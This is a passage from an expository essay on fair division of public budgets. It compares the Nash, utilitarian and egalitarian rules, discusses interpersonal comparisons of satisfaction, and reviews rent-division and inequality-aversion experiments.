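The main argument for the Nash rule is that it gives groups influence in proportion to their size. Wagner and Meir prove that with three or more services, no other rule in their family does this, even for single-minded voters. A group of $s$ of the $n$ voters should get $s/n$ of the budget. For this split to be the best one for all group sizes, $s f'(s/n)$ must be the same for every group, so $t f'(t)$ must be constant. Only the logarithm has this property, apart from changes of scale that don't affect the result.

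Under proportional shares, groups also gain nothing by merging or splitting. If the second and third parties in the parliament merge, they keep the same 52.4% of the seats under the Nash rule. With $\lambda=2$ their combined share falls from 59.7% to 51.2%, so they do better as two parties. With $\lambda=0.5$ it rises from 37.9% to 54.8%, which lets them overtake the largest party. A city that used either of the last two rules would have to worry about how supporters of similar services were grouped, much as the equitable allocation makes it worry about how it lists its services.

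Fain and colleagues argue from a stronger condition called the *core*. An allocation is in the core if no group of voters could make all its members better off by taking its proportional share of the budget and spending it alone. A group with 30% of the voters, for example, could take 30% of the budget. They object to the egalitarian rule because, when $n-1$ voters want one project and a single voter wants another, it splits the budget evenly, which favours one person at the expense of everyone else.

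The Nash rule is always in the core when satisfaction is proportional to spending, as with approval ballots. It is also in the core when the benefit from each service is a multiple of the square root of spending, as in many of the examples above, but not for every set of benefit functions. Under overlap, it can fall outside the core. Wagner and Meir give an example where 30% of voters want everything spent on A, 30% want half each for A and B, and 40% want everything spent on C. The Nash rule splits the money equally between A and C, so everyone has a satisfaction of 0.5. But the first two groups could use their 60% share to spend 55% of the budget on A and 5% on B, which would give each of their members a satisfaction of 0.55.

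Another argument for the Nash rule applies when people pay into the budget voluntarily. In 2017, more than 10 million Italian taxpayers each directed 0.5% of their income tax to one non-profit organisation, for a total of over 300 million euros. In *Funding Public Projects*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) consider pooling the money and letting each person support several organisations. They prove that the Nash rule, with each person weighted by their contribution, can always be carried out by spending each person's money only on projects they value.

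Suppose two people contribute 100 euros each. The first values only a food bank. The second values each euro given to a theatre three times as much as a euro given to the food bank. The utilitarian rule gives all 200 euros to the theatre, including the 100 from the first person, who doesn't value it. The Nash rule gives 150 euros to the food bank and 50 to the theatre. The two can achieve this by directing the first person's 100 euros to the food bank and splitting the second person's equally between the food bank and the theatre.

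Brandl and colleagues also describe a way to reach this result without solving the maximisation directly. Each project starts with 100 euros. The second person gets a quarter of their satisfaction from the food bank, so they give it a quarter of their money, which raises its total to 125 euros and lowers the other project's to 75. If they keep adjusting their gifts by the same rule, the food bank's total rises to 136, then 141, and approaches 150.

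Under the Nash rule, when someone contributes more, spending on the projects they value rises by at least the same amount. Neither the utilitarian nor the egalitarian rule ensures this. If 99 people contribute 100 euros each for one organisation and one person contributes 100 euros for another, the egalitarian rule gives each organisation 5,000 euros, so the 99 would do better to leave and donate their 9,900 euros themselves.

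### What an egalitarian can answer

The last argument depends on people owning the money they contribute, and Brandl and colleagues name this ownership as the main difference between their model and earlier work. Residents can't withdraw their share of a city budget, and paying tax doesn't entitle each of them to decide how $1/n$ of it is spent. An egalitarian can therefore reject the core's starting point, that every group has a claim to its own fraction of the money. The city could instead owe each resident a decent level of service.

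Dividing a budget in proportion to group size also leaves members of smaller groups less satisfied. In the example with 70% and 30%, each supporter of education has a satisfaction of 0.7 and each supporter of transport has 0.3, only because fewer people support transport. A smaller group needs less money to give each member the same amount of a private good, but a public good can cost as much for a few people as for many. A lift at a station costs the same whether ten passengers need it or a thousand, so a budget proportional to their number may not cover it.

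The price-of-fairness results also give some support to the egalitarian rule. With ten services, it achieves at least a tenth of the greatest total satisfaction however many people vote, but the Nash rule's guarantee to the worst-off voter falls towards zero as the number of voters grows. Under the Nash rule, a lone dissenter is guaranteed 1% of the budget in a town of 100 voters and 0.001% in a city of 100,000.

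An even split is still unattractive when 999 residents want education and one wants transport, because 999 people would lose half of what they could have had. An egalitarian can avoid that by choosing a finite $\lambda$. At $\lambda=2$, transport gets 3.1% of the budget, compared with 0.1% under the Nash rule, and education gets 96.9%. At $\lambda=5$, transport gets 20.1% and education gets 79.9%. Overlap can't be used to decide which of these is better, because it counts each percentage point up to a voter's ideal equally. In practice, 3.1% might pay for a useful minibus service or for only half of a bridge, which nobody could use.

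## Can one person's satisfaction be compared with another's?

To find an equitable allocation, a city has to know when someone who cares only about schools is as satisfied as someone who cares only about buses. Wagner and Meir's model assumes that everyone gets the same benefit from a given service and that each person's weights add up to one, so nobody counts as harder to please. But someone still has to choose the benefit functions, and that choice can greatly change how much money each service receives.

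### Who is easier to please?

Suppose a city divides 50 million between education and transport, and the benefit from each is the square root of spending in millions. The equitable allocation is 25 million each. If an official then decides that transport gives twice as much benefit for the same money, $2\sqrt X$ instead of $\sqrt X$, education needs four times as much money as transport to give the same benefit. The equitable allocation becomes 40 million for education and 10 million for transport, so transport loses 15 million because the official raised the estimate of its benefit.

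The ballots can't show whether the official is right. For a resident whose ideal split is even, the city infers weights of 1/2 and 1/2 with the old functions, and 2/3 and 1/3 with the new ones. If education gets $X_1$ and transport gets $X_2$, the resident's satisfaction changes from $\tfrac12\sqrt{X_1}+\tfrac12\sqrt{X_2}$ to

$$\tfrac23\sqrt{X_1}+\tfrac13\cdot2\sqrt{X_2}=\tfrac23\left(\sqrt{X_1}+\sqrt{X_2}\right).$$

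The new figure is always 4/3 of the old one, so the resident would make the same choice between any two splits. A vote on the tax wouldn't help either, because the inferred weight on money rises by the same factor.

However, the factor differs from person to person. It is 1 for someone who cares only about education and 2 for someone who cares only about transport. Doubling the benefit function therefore amounts to claiming that people who care about transport are easier to please, even though everyone's weights still add up to one.

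The utilitarian rule depends on the same claim but shifts money in the opposite direction. Suppose half the residents care only about education and half only about transport. Doubling the transport supporters' satisfaction would raise transport's share from 50% to 80% under the utilitarian rule. The Nash rule would keep the even split, because the doubling multiplies the product of residents' satisfactions by the same number under every split.

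Another way to avoid the problem is to rescale each person's satisfaction so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. *On relative egalitarianism* studies the rule that applies leximin to these scores. In the example, a single-minded supporter of either service would score $\sqrt{X/50}$ when that service gets $X$ million, whatever the official thought of transport, so the split would stay even. But using this scale means assuming that everybody's favourite budget is equally good for them, which is also a judgement about how easily people are pleased.

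### Levels, gains and gaps

The equitable allocation stays the same if the official applies the same increasing transformation to every benefit function. Suppose the benefits are $\sqrt X$ and $2\sqrt X$, and the official squares both. At allocations of 40 and 10 million, both benefits equal 6.3 before squaring and 40 after. An increasing transformation keeps equal numbers equal and never changes which of two numbers is larger, so the allocation with the highest minimum benefit stays the same. That allocation is the equitable one even when full equality is impossible.

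The size of the gap is less stable. The table compares two other ways of dividing the 50 million.

| Scale | Benefits at 25 and 25 million | Gap | Benefits at 49 and 1 million | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 and 10 | 5 | 7 and 2 | 5 |
| Squared | 25 and 100 | 75 | 49 and 4 | 45 |
| Logarithm | 1.61 and 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.95 and 0.69 | 1.25 |

The two splits have equal gaps on the original scale. After squaring, the second split has the smaller gap, but on the logarithmic scale the first does. The lowest benefit is higher under the first split on all three scales.

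This matters for a city that looks at its actual voters. The city could still recognise exact equality by comparing only levels of satisfaction, but exact equality left both Ann and Ben worse off. To choose the efficient budget with the smallest gap, or to weigh the gap against total satisfaction, the city has to compare gaps of different sizes.

Economists long doubted that one person's satisfaction could be compared with another's. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and proved an impossibility theorem about rules that do without such comparisons. If such a rule works for all possible preferences, respects unanimous ones and ranks any two options without regard to the others, it must let one person dictate the result. Hammond (1976), in *Why ethical measures of inequality need interpersonal comparisons*, points out that without these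 comparisons a ranking of income distributions would also have to be dictatorial, which makes measuring inequality impossible.

Sen (1999) explained in a Nobel lecture that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds if we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another, but not if we know who is better off than whom. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) explains that knowing the strength of preferences doesn't help because one person's strength of preference can be seen only by comparing at least three options, and Arrow's theorem requires the rule to consider each pair separately.

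Sen's approach is to classify rules by the comparisons they require. A rule that requires only certain comparisons must give the same result after any change to the satisfaction numbers that preserves those comparisons.

| Rule | Question it has to answer | Changes that don't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian, leximin | Is the commuter better off than the parent? | The same increasing transformation for everyone |
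| Utilitarian | Does the commuter gain more than the parent loses? | Adding a different constant for each person, or multiplying everyone's satisfaction by the same positive number |
| Smallest gap | Is the gap between these two people larger than the gap between those two? | Adding the same constant for everyone, or multiplying everyone's satisfaction by the same positive number |

Unlike the utilitarian rule, the smallest-gap criterion requires information about how well off people are to begin with, because it compares differences in satisfaction between people and not only each person's gains. It therefore requires the most information of these rules, except in the special case where it agrees with the egalitarian rule.

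### How levels lead to leximin

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that leximin is the only rule that meets six conditions, provided that there are at least three options and that people's satisfaction can take any values:

- *Independence*: the ranking of two options depends only on people's satisfaction with those two.
- *Strong Pareto*: a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody is an improvement.
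- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which person has which satisfaction.
- *Level comparisons only*: the ranking stays the same if everyone's satisfaction undergoes the same increasing transformation.
- *Separability*: people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the ranking.
- *Minimal equity*: the rule is not leximax, which reverses leximin by giving priority to the best-off.

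The result depends mostly on the fourth condition. Suppose a change affects only two people's satisfaction, raising the worse-off person's from 3 to 3.01 and lowering the better-off person's from 9 to 4. In another case, the change raises the worse-off person's from 3 to 8 and lowers the better-off person's from 9 to 8.1. The four numbers come in the same order both times, so stretching the scale turns one case into the other. A rule that uses only levels must therefore treat the two cases alike, and must either always favour the worse-off person or always favour the better-off one. Minimal equity rules out always favouring the better-off person.

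Repetition extends this priority to large groups. Leximin lets a thousand residents fall from 9 to 4 to raise one from 3 to 3.01. This change can be split into a thousand steps, each of which raises the worst-off person by 0.00001 and lowers one other person from 9 to 4. Each step is an improvement under leximin, so the whole change must be one too. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proves that a rule which follows leximin in conflicts between two people must follow it in all conflicts.

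If the fourth condition allows comparisons of gains instead of levels, the first four conditions single out the utilitarian rule. So the theorem is a weak argument for leximin, because its conditions exclude information about how much people gain or lose. d'Aspremont and Gevers themselves doubt that a planner who can compare people at all would save much by ignoring part of the comparison.

Comparing both levels and gains makes other rules possible, but Roberts shows that these are still limited. Suppose a planner considers satisfactions of 10 and 10 exactly as good as 8 and 14. Doubling everyone's distance from 10 only changes the scale, so the planner must also consider 10 and 10 as good as 6 and 18. Concern about inequality therefore can't become stronger as inequality grows. Rules with constant inequality aversion also require a scale with a natural zero, because they give extra weight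 to someone who is half as satisfied as another person, and "half as satisfied" has no meaning without one.

### The people in between

Even if satisfaction is fully comparable, the largest gap may be a poor measure of inequality. Suppose one person in a town of 100 has a satisfaction of 3, one has 9 and the other 98 have 6. In another town, 50 people have 3 and 50 have 9. The gap is 6 in both towns. Statisticians call this measure the *range*, and *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (2021) describes it as rather crude because it ignores everyone between the extremes.

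*Measure of Morality* (2025) relates the range to Temkin's idea that worse-off people have complaints about inequality. They may complain that they have less than the best-off person or less than the average, and an observer may add up the complaints or consider only the worst-off person's. The range is the worst-off person's complaint when compared with the best-off person. Adding up the complaints of everyone below the average instead gives 3 in the first town and 150 in the second.

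Economists usually expect a measure of inequality to fall after a Pigou–Dalton transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one. *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems* (2016) distinguishes this strong requirement from a weak one, which requires only that the measure not rise. The range meets the weak requirement but not the strong one. If four people have 3, 4, 8 and 9, moving 1 unit from the person with 8 to the person with 4 leaves the range at 6. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) makes the same criticism of measures that consider only the worst-off person, such as the plain egalitarian rule.

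The criticism applies only when a gap remains, because when the gap is zero nobody is in between. A gap remains when a legal minimum prevents equality, or when a city uses a moderate penalty that narrows the gap without closing it. Even then, the range may be a better guide in practice than these examples suggest. D'Ambrosio, Bossert and Kamaga (2021), in *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement*, report that some simple measures based on extremes and averages correlate surprisingly well with more complex ones.

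### Equal spending instead of equal satisfaction

A city could avoid these comparisons by looking at how much it spends on each person's wishes. Maly, Rey and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Fairness in Participatory Budgeting via Equality of Resources*, for votes on projects with fixed prices. They doubt that anyone can infer satisfaction from a project's cost. In Toulouse in 2019, residents could vote for a cycling project at 390,000 euros and for birdhouses at 2,000 euros. The two seem unlikely to please their supporters equally, but a more expensive project isn't always better. Two parks of the same size may differ in price only because land costs more in one neighbourhood.

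Their measure, the *share*, divides the cost of each funded project equally among the people who voted for it. If $A_i$ is the set of projects that voter $i$ approves, $\pi$ is the set that the city funds, $c(p)$ is the cost of project $p$ and $n_p$ is the number of its supporters, then

$$\text{share}_i(\pi)=\sum_{p\in\pi\cap A_i}\frac{c(p)}{n_p}.$$

Suppose the budget is 8 and projects P, Q and R cost 6, 2 and 2. Two voters approve P and Q, one approves only P, and one approves only R. Funding the two most popular projects, P and Q, gives the four voters shares of 3, 3, 2 and 0. Funding P and R gives everyone a share of 2. This follows an example from the paper, which gives P's cost as 8 but uses 6 in its calculations.

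A voter's *fair share* is the budget divided by the number of voters, or the share they would get if every project they approve were funded, whichever is less. Giving everyone their fair share isn't always possible. If two voters want different projects and the city can afford only one, one voter gets nothing. A weaker requirement is that each voter be at most one project short of their fair share, but this too can be impossible to meet. Suppose three projects cost 3 each, the budget is 5, and each of three voters approves a different pair. The city can fund only one project, which leaves one voter with nothing. Another project would give that voter 1.5, less than the fair share of 1.67.

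Maly and colleagues attribute such failures to the fixed prices, but overlapping tastes can cause them too. Suppose one resident wants only education, another only transport and a third both, and the city can divide its budget between the two services in any proportion. Each service has two supporters, who are each credited with half the spending on it, so the third resident's share is always half the budget. The most equal division possible gives the other two a quarter each, instead of a third.

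Some weaker guarantees are always possible. One is *local fair share*, under which the city can't leave a project unfunded if all its supporters would still be below their fair share after it was added. An adapted version of the *method of equal shares* guarantees this. It gives each voter an equal part of the budget in virtual money, then repeatedly funds a project that its supporters can afford together. At each step it picks the project whose largest individual contribution is smallest relative to an equal split of the cost. It stops when no remaining project is affordable for its supporters.

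A guarantee for groups is harder to achieve. If a group's proportional part of the budget can cover certain projects that all its members approve, at least one member should get as large a share as those projects would provide. The city can always choose projects that meet this condition, but no fast method can always find them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

Maly and colleagues also tested the idea on 353 real participatory budgets with up to 65 projects each. For most of these, they calculated the best possible result, capping each voter at 100% of their fair share. Voters could get about 45% of their fair share on average in elections with few projects and 75% in those with many. Only one election, with three projects and 198 voters, allowed everyone a full fair share. It didn't help to remove projects with very few supporters. It did help to remove every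 project that cost more than its supporters' proportional part of the budget, but that eliminated 30% to 70% of the projects.

By that measure, the common method of funding the most popular projects first did very well compared with the best possible result, probably because it spent about 90% of the budget, while versions of the method of equal shares spent about 40%. Maly and colleagues therefore used a second measure that also penalises giving anyone more than their fair share. On this measure, the method of equal shares did better than another proportional method, sequential Phragmén. But the version designed for equal spending did slightly worse than one that assumes satisfaction is proportional to cost.

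When a budget is divisible and each resident wants only one service, equal spending per person gives the same proportional split as the Nash rule.

### Expensive tastes

Maly and colleagues credit the idea of equal resources to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who objected that equal satisfaction favours people with *expensive tastes*. If one person needs champagne to be as content as another is with beer, equal satisfaction requires giving the first person more money. In the city with 50 million, when transport gives twice as much benefit as education for the same money, people who care only about education are like the champagne drinker. The equitable allocation spends 40 million on education, and Dworkin's objection is that others shouldn't have to pay for that.

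But schools may be expensive for reasons that have nothing to do with taste. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) describes a related disagreement between Rawls and Sen. Rawls judges a society by how it distributes goods such as liberty and income, and treats people's satisfaction as their own responsibility. Sen agrees that people are responsible for their preferences, but points out that some are less able to use goods to do what they want, for example because of a disability. He therefore thinks justice should be concerned with what people are able to do and be.

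Equal spending can leave people badly served if their needs cost more to meet. If a journey costs three times as much for a wheelchair user as for other passengers, equal spending pays for a third as many journeys for the wheelchair user. If the supporters of two parks get equal amounts of money, those in the neighbourhood with more expensive land get a smaller park.

The share also makes a need look expensive when few people have it. A station lift that costs 200,000 euros adds 20,000 euros to each supporter's share if ten people vote for it, but only 200 euros if a thousand do, although each supporter gets the same use from it in both cases. Neither equal spending nor equal satisfaction distinguishes a costly taste from a costly need, so a city that cares about the difference has to judge each service separately.

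The comparison can be made in the benefit functions. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that the numbers in this kind of theory could measure what people are able to do instead of their satisfaction. The benefit from transport might then be the number of jobs and clinics that a resident can reach within half an hour. This is easier to measure than satisfaction, but the city would still need to decide how many clinics within reach are worth as much as a smaller school class.

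### Where could the benefit functions come from?

Wagner and Meir suggest estimating benefit functions by experiment, as researchers have already done for people's attitudes to losing money. They say an experiment by Garg and others, in which participants voted on both taxes and spending, may be evidence that diminishing returns describe preferences better than distance does. Amster and colleagues tested particular formulas in their polls, but no formula came close to describing everyone's preferences.

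Such experiments ask people which budgets they prefer. With enough answers, researchers could estimate how quickly the returns from each service fall, and whether a logarithm or a square root fits better. But they couldn't find out whether transport gives twice as much benefit as education, because no resident's choices depend on it. Researchers could also ask residents directly for satisfaction scores, but Maly and colleagues think this would demand a lot from voters and that the scores might still not be comparable.

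The equivalence with the egalitarian rule makes comparison easier, because the city needs to compare only levels of satisfaction. A panel could judge whether someone who relies on buses in a city that spends 10 million on transport is better or worse served than someone who relies on schools in a city that spends 40 million on education. Roberts distinguishes comparisons that are meaningless from those that merely lack information, and argues that it may be possible to estimate the missing information.

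The estimates may not need to be exact. Sen defends *partial comparability*, which allows some comparisons between people without requiring that every comparison be possible. For example, people can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if they can't quantify anyone's loss.

Suppose the panel agrees only that transport gives between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much benefit as education for the same money. With square-root benefits and a budget of 50 million, the equitable allocation then gives education between 34.6 and 43.1 million. Whatever the true ratio within the agreed limits, any split outside this range has a larger gap between the two benefits, and a lower minimum benefit, than the split at the nearer end of the range. The panel can therefore reject an even split of 25 million each before it agrees on where in this 8.5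 million range education's share should fall.

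## Do people find the smallest gap fair?

Even if a panel agreed on the benefit functions, residents might not think the resulting budget fair. The most direct test of a smallest-gap rule concerns a different problem, in which flatmates decide who gets which room and how much rent each pays. Rooms are private goods, each going to one person, and a lower rent can make up for a bad room. A city can't compensate a bus commuter in this way for a budget that favours schools.

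### Dividing rooms and rent

In *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, by Gal, Mash and colleagues, each flatmate puts a value on each room, and each person's values add up to the total rent. A person's utility is the value of the room they get minus the rent they pay for it. A division is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have another room at that room's rent.

An envy-free division always exists, but it may be very unequal. Suppose three flatmates share a flat that costs $3, and each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. If one pays the whole $3 and the others live for free, nobody envies anyone, because the person who pays has no use for the free rooms. Their utilities are then 0, 3 and 3, whereas a rent of $1 each would give everyone 2.

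Gal and colleagues therefore look for the best of the envy-free divisions. Their *equitable* solution minimises the largest difference in utility between any two flatmates, and their *maximin* solution maximises the lowest utility. They prove that every maximin solution is equitable, but the converse does not always hold. In the basic budget model, by contrast, the two goals always lead to the same allocation.

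A real case from Spliddit, a free website for fair division, illustrates the difference. Three flatmates, here called Uma, Victor and Wendy, had a total rent of $2,935 and valued the rooms as follows:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uma | $2,227 | $708 | $0 |
| Victor | $258 | $1,378 | $1,299 |
| Wendy | $1,000 | $1,000 | $935 |

Uma gets room 1, Victor room 2 and Wendy room 3. Victor values Wendy's room at $364 more than she does. If he doesn't envy her, he must be at least as well off as he would be in her room at her rent, so he is always at least $364 better off than she is. No envy-free division can have a smaller gap, but more than one has a gap of exactly $364:

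| Solution | Rents of Uma, Victor and Wendy | Utilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and equitable | $1,813, $600, $521 | 414, 778, 414 | 364 |
| Equitable only | $1,571, $722, $643 | 656, 656, 292 | 364 |

The second solution lowers Uma's rent by $243 and raises Victor's and Wendy's by about $121 each. The gap between Victor and Wendy stays the same, but Wendy loses more than a quarter of her utility.

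The proof that a maximin solution is always equitable uses chains of people in which each person is indifferent, at the current rents, between their own room and the next person's. In a maximin solution, such a chain leads from every better-off flatmate to one of the worst-off. If some flatmates had no such chain, they could pay slightly more rent and everyone else slightly less without anyone becoming envious. The lowest utility would then rise, which is impossible in a maximin solution.

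Now suppose that another envy-free division had a smaller gap. Its lowest utility can't be higher than in the maximin solution, so let it be lower by $\varepsilon \ge 0$. Anyone who was worst off then pays at most $\varepsilon$ more rent. For the gap to shrink, the rent of anyone who was best off must rise by more than $\varepsilon$. Somewhere along the chain from a best-off flatmate to a worst-off one, a person's rent must therefore rise by more than the next person's. That person was indifferent between the two rooms at the old rents and now envies the next person, so the new division isn't envy-free.

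A computer can find either solution in two steps. It first assigns the rooms so that their total value to the people who get them is as high as possible. Every envy-free division does this, and if several assignments tie, the same envy-free rents work for all of them and give everyone the same utility. Number the rooms so that person $i$ gets room $i$, and write $v_{ij}$ for the value that person $i$ puts on room $j$ and $p_j$ for that room's rent. The second step is a linear program, which for the maximin solution is

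$$\begin{aligned}\max\; R\quad\text{subject to}\quad & R\le v_{ii}-p_i &&\text{for every } i,\\ & v_{ii}-p_i\ge v_{ij}-p_j &&\text{for every } i,j,\\ & \textstyle\sum_j p_j=\text{total rent}.\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint makes $R$ the lowest utility, the second rules out envy, and the third ensures that the flatmates pay the whole rent. For the equitable solution, the first constraint becomes

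$$R\le(v_{ii}-p_i)-(v_{jj}-p_j)\quad\text{for every } i,j.$$

The largest possible $R$ is then minus the smallest possible gap.

### Ratings from real flatmates

Spliddit adopted the maximin solution in April 2015, and by February 2016 its users had created 13,277 rent problems, many of them only to try out the website. Gal and colleagues kept 1,358 genuine problems from 2015 and analysed the 1,303 with two, three or four flatmates. They compared the maximin solution with an arbitrary envy-free division, found by solving the linear program with nothing to maximise.

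On average, the maximin solution narrowed the gap by 9% of the total rent and raised the lowest utility by 4%. It improved both in more than 90% of the flats. The improvements were largest in flats of two, at 11% and 6%, and smallest in flats of four, at 5% and 2%.

The researchers then invited 344 Spliddit users to a study and paid $10 to each of the 46 who took part. Each participant saw two divisions of their own flat in random order, the maximin solution and an arbitrary envy-free division. Both divisions gave each person the same room, but the rents could differ. The researchers changed the other flatmates' names and altered their valuations by up to 15% to protect their privacy. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how happy they were with their own room and rent, and how fair the division was to the others.

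| Average rating | Arbitrary envy-free division | Maximin solution |
|---|---|---|
| Own room and rent | 3.19 | 4.27 |
| Fairness to the others | 2.82 | 4.15 |

The maximin solution scored significantly higher on both questions (p < 0.04). In one flat, the arbitrary division gave the participant a utility of $21 and the two flatmates $186 and $825, and the participant wrote, "It looks like I am overpaying." The maximin solution gave all three $344.

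Gal and colleagues believe that the smaller gap was a major reason for the higher ratings, since many participants mentioned it in their comments and the lowest utility rose by much less than the gap fell. Participants' ratings of their own deals give this some support. Total utility is the same in every envy-free division of a flat, so switching to maximin doesn't change the flatmates' average utility, yet participants rated their own deals more than a point higher. But an extra $100 may matter more to someone who is overpaying than to someone with a bargain, which would raise the average rating even if nobody cared about the gap.

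The study also can't show that people want a small gap for its own sake, because the maximin solution does more for the worst-off flatmate as well. With two flatmates, narrowing the gap by $2 always raises the lower utility by $1, so the two goals can't be tested separately. With more flatmates, a test would need to offer people a smaller gap that leaves the worst-off flatmate with less. The researchers couldn't have run this test because, by the theorem, no envy-free division has a smaller gap than the maximin solution.

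Because the total is fixed, the flatmates as a group lose nothing from equality, but a city's residents can. Ann and Ben, for example, both lose satisfaction when their city moves to the equal split. Nobody in the rent study had to choose between divisions of that kind.

### Choices that separate the motives

In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, Engelmann and Strobel explain how easily experimenters can confuse a dislike of inequality with other motives. Someone who prefers payoffs of 8, 8 and 8 to payoffs of 9, 8 and 4 may want equality, but may also want a higher total or a better result for the poorest person. Adding a third option of 11, 10 and 9 would help separate these motives, because only someone who dislikes inequality would still choose 8, 8 and 8.

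In their experiments, 586 students in Berlin each chose one of three ways to divide a sum of Deutschmarks among three people. In most versions, they didn't know which of the three they would be, but their choice counted only if they turned out to be person 2. The table shows two versions, with 30 students each, in which the division with the smallest gap doesn't also have a higher minimum. Person 2, the chooser, gets the same amount under every option.

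| Version | Person 1, chooser, person 3 | Total | Lowest | Gap | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser in the middle | 16, 8, 5 | 29 | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| | 13, 8, 3 | 24 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| | 10, 8, 1 | 19 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Chooser is poorest | 14, 4, 5 | 23 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| | 11, 4, 6 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| | 8, 4, 7 | 19 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

When narrowing the gap meant making both other people poorer, 21 of 30 students left it as wide as possible, and only one chose the smallest gap. In another version, the chooser received 7 marks for the widest gap and 9 for the smallest, and 23 of 30 students still chose the widest, giving up money to avoid narrowing the gap in this way.

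When the chooser was the poorest, a third of the students chose the smallest gap, which left the lowest payoff unchanged but reduced the total. Some may have cared about fairness, but others may just have disliked being far behind.

Engelmann and Strobel also analysed the choices from most of the versions together. Students were more likely to choose an option if it had a higher total or a higher minimum. Two standard measures of inequality aversion, which compare the chooser's payoff with those of the others, explained little beyond this. One of these measures appeared to have a strong effect only when the researchers left the lowest payoff out of the analysis. Leaving it out can therefore make concern for the worst-off person look like a dislike of gaps.

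Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, reply that the results arose partly because the participants were economics students, who care more about the total than people from other fields do. This could well matter when a higher total means less equality, but it seems less likely that many non-economists would choose 10, 8 and 1 over 16, 8 and 5.

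These experiments are also limited because none of their options was perfectly equal. Engelmann and Strobel suggest that people may care more about inequality when perfect equality is possible, as it often is in the budget model.

### When people can choose equality

In *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) had 204 people in Bonn bargain by computer in groups of two or three. Each group divided imaginary goods that were worth different amounts of money to different members, and members received nothing for a round if they couldn't agree. About 70% of the agreements had the smallest possible gap.

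The gap mattered far more than envy. In three of the problems, pairs could choose a nearly equal result, such as 46 and 47, in which one person would have preferred the other's goods. They could also choose an envy-free result with a gap of 17, such as 55 and 38. Of 72 pairs, 62 chose the nearly equal result and four chose the envy-free one. But the totals were about the same, so the smaller gap again meant a higher minimum.

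In another problem, both people could have 45, or one could have 46 and the other 75. The second result is better for both, but 22 of the 43 pairs that reached agreement chose 45 each. The person who would have had 46 gave up only one unit, worth about four cents.

Herreiner and Puppe (2009) suggest in *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences* that bargainers start from the most equal result, then look for something better for everyone that doesn't create too much inequality. Bargainers rarely turned down an improvement for both when they saw how each person ranked the possible bundles but not what the bundles were worth. Exact figures seem to make people more protective of equality. A city that published a satisfaction score for each group of residents might therefore increase demand for equal scores.

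Agreements in bargaining don't necessarily show what people think is fair, because each side also considers what the other will accept. Chmura, Kube and colleagues, in *Testing (Beliefs about) Social Preferences*, studied this with pairs who couldn't communicate. Each person chose between an option that gave both people 225 points and an alternative that gave both more, but usually unequally. If their choices didn't match, neither earned any points. In all five versions, the alternative gave the second person 250 points, while the first person's payoff ranged from 250 to 475.

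Of 100 pairs, 43 settled on the alternative, nine settled on equality and 48 failed to match. People who would have received less under the alternative were no more reluctant to choose it when the inequality was larger. But when the first person's payoff rose from 325 to 375, the share of first persons who chose the alternative fell from 80% to 50%. Many participants explained that they had tried to guess what the other person would do. Chmura and colleagues conclude that people's belief that others want equality explains the results better than their own desire for it. Equal agreements in bargaining may therefore overstate how many people want equality.

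A questionnaire avoids this problem by asking people to decide for others. *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007) reports one in which 267 students in Bonn chose the division of goods they considered fairest, mostly as impartial arbiters. They could leave goods undistributed. For four problems, the table compares the division with the smallest gap to another that leaves nobody worse off, though some students chose neither.

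| Smallest gap | Chosen by | Better for some or all | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 48 | 70% | 49, 53 | 23% |
| 45, 45, 45 | 26% | 47, 45, 52 | 13% |
| 31, 31, 31 | 17% | 32, 33, 32 | 64% |
| 45, 45, 45 | 9% | 52, 48, 51 | 50% |

In the first problem, 70% of the students threw away a good worth 5 to either person, perhaps because giving it to one of the two would have widened the gap. If so, they were levelling down, although they had nothing to gain from it and no partner to satisfy.

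Equality was much less popular in the last two problems, where everyone could do better without it. Ann and Ben could also both do better without it, so most of these students might well reject the equal split in their case. Another possibility is that the students were trying to prevent envy, since the most popular result in the first, third and fourth problems is also envy-free. If so, their answers are weak evidence about a city budget, in which nobody has a separate bundle to envy.

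### Judging a shared budget

The experiments in Rosenfeld and Talmon's *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (2021) are closer to decisions about public goods, because each project can benefit several parties at once. The researchers asked 100 Israeli and Polish students to imagine managing a shopping mall of five shops, with a grant of 10 million shekels to spend. Possible projects included a lift and a larger car park. Each project had a fixed price and would raise each shop's revenue by a known amount. In each of five cases, the students saw the sets of projects that five different rules would fund and chose the most appropriate set.

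| Rule | Choices in Israel | Choices in Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 37.1% | 40.8% |
| Utilitarian | 30.7% | 29.2% |
| Egalitarian | 20.5% | 17.4% |
| Two proportional methods together | 11.7% | 11.9% |

Having students choose from five options doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. When 15 other students put together their own sets of projects, about 30% of their answers matched the Nash rule, 30% the utilitarian rule and 15% the egalitarian rule.

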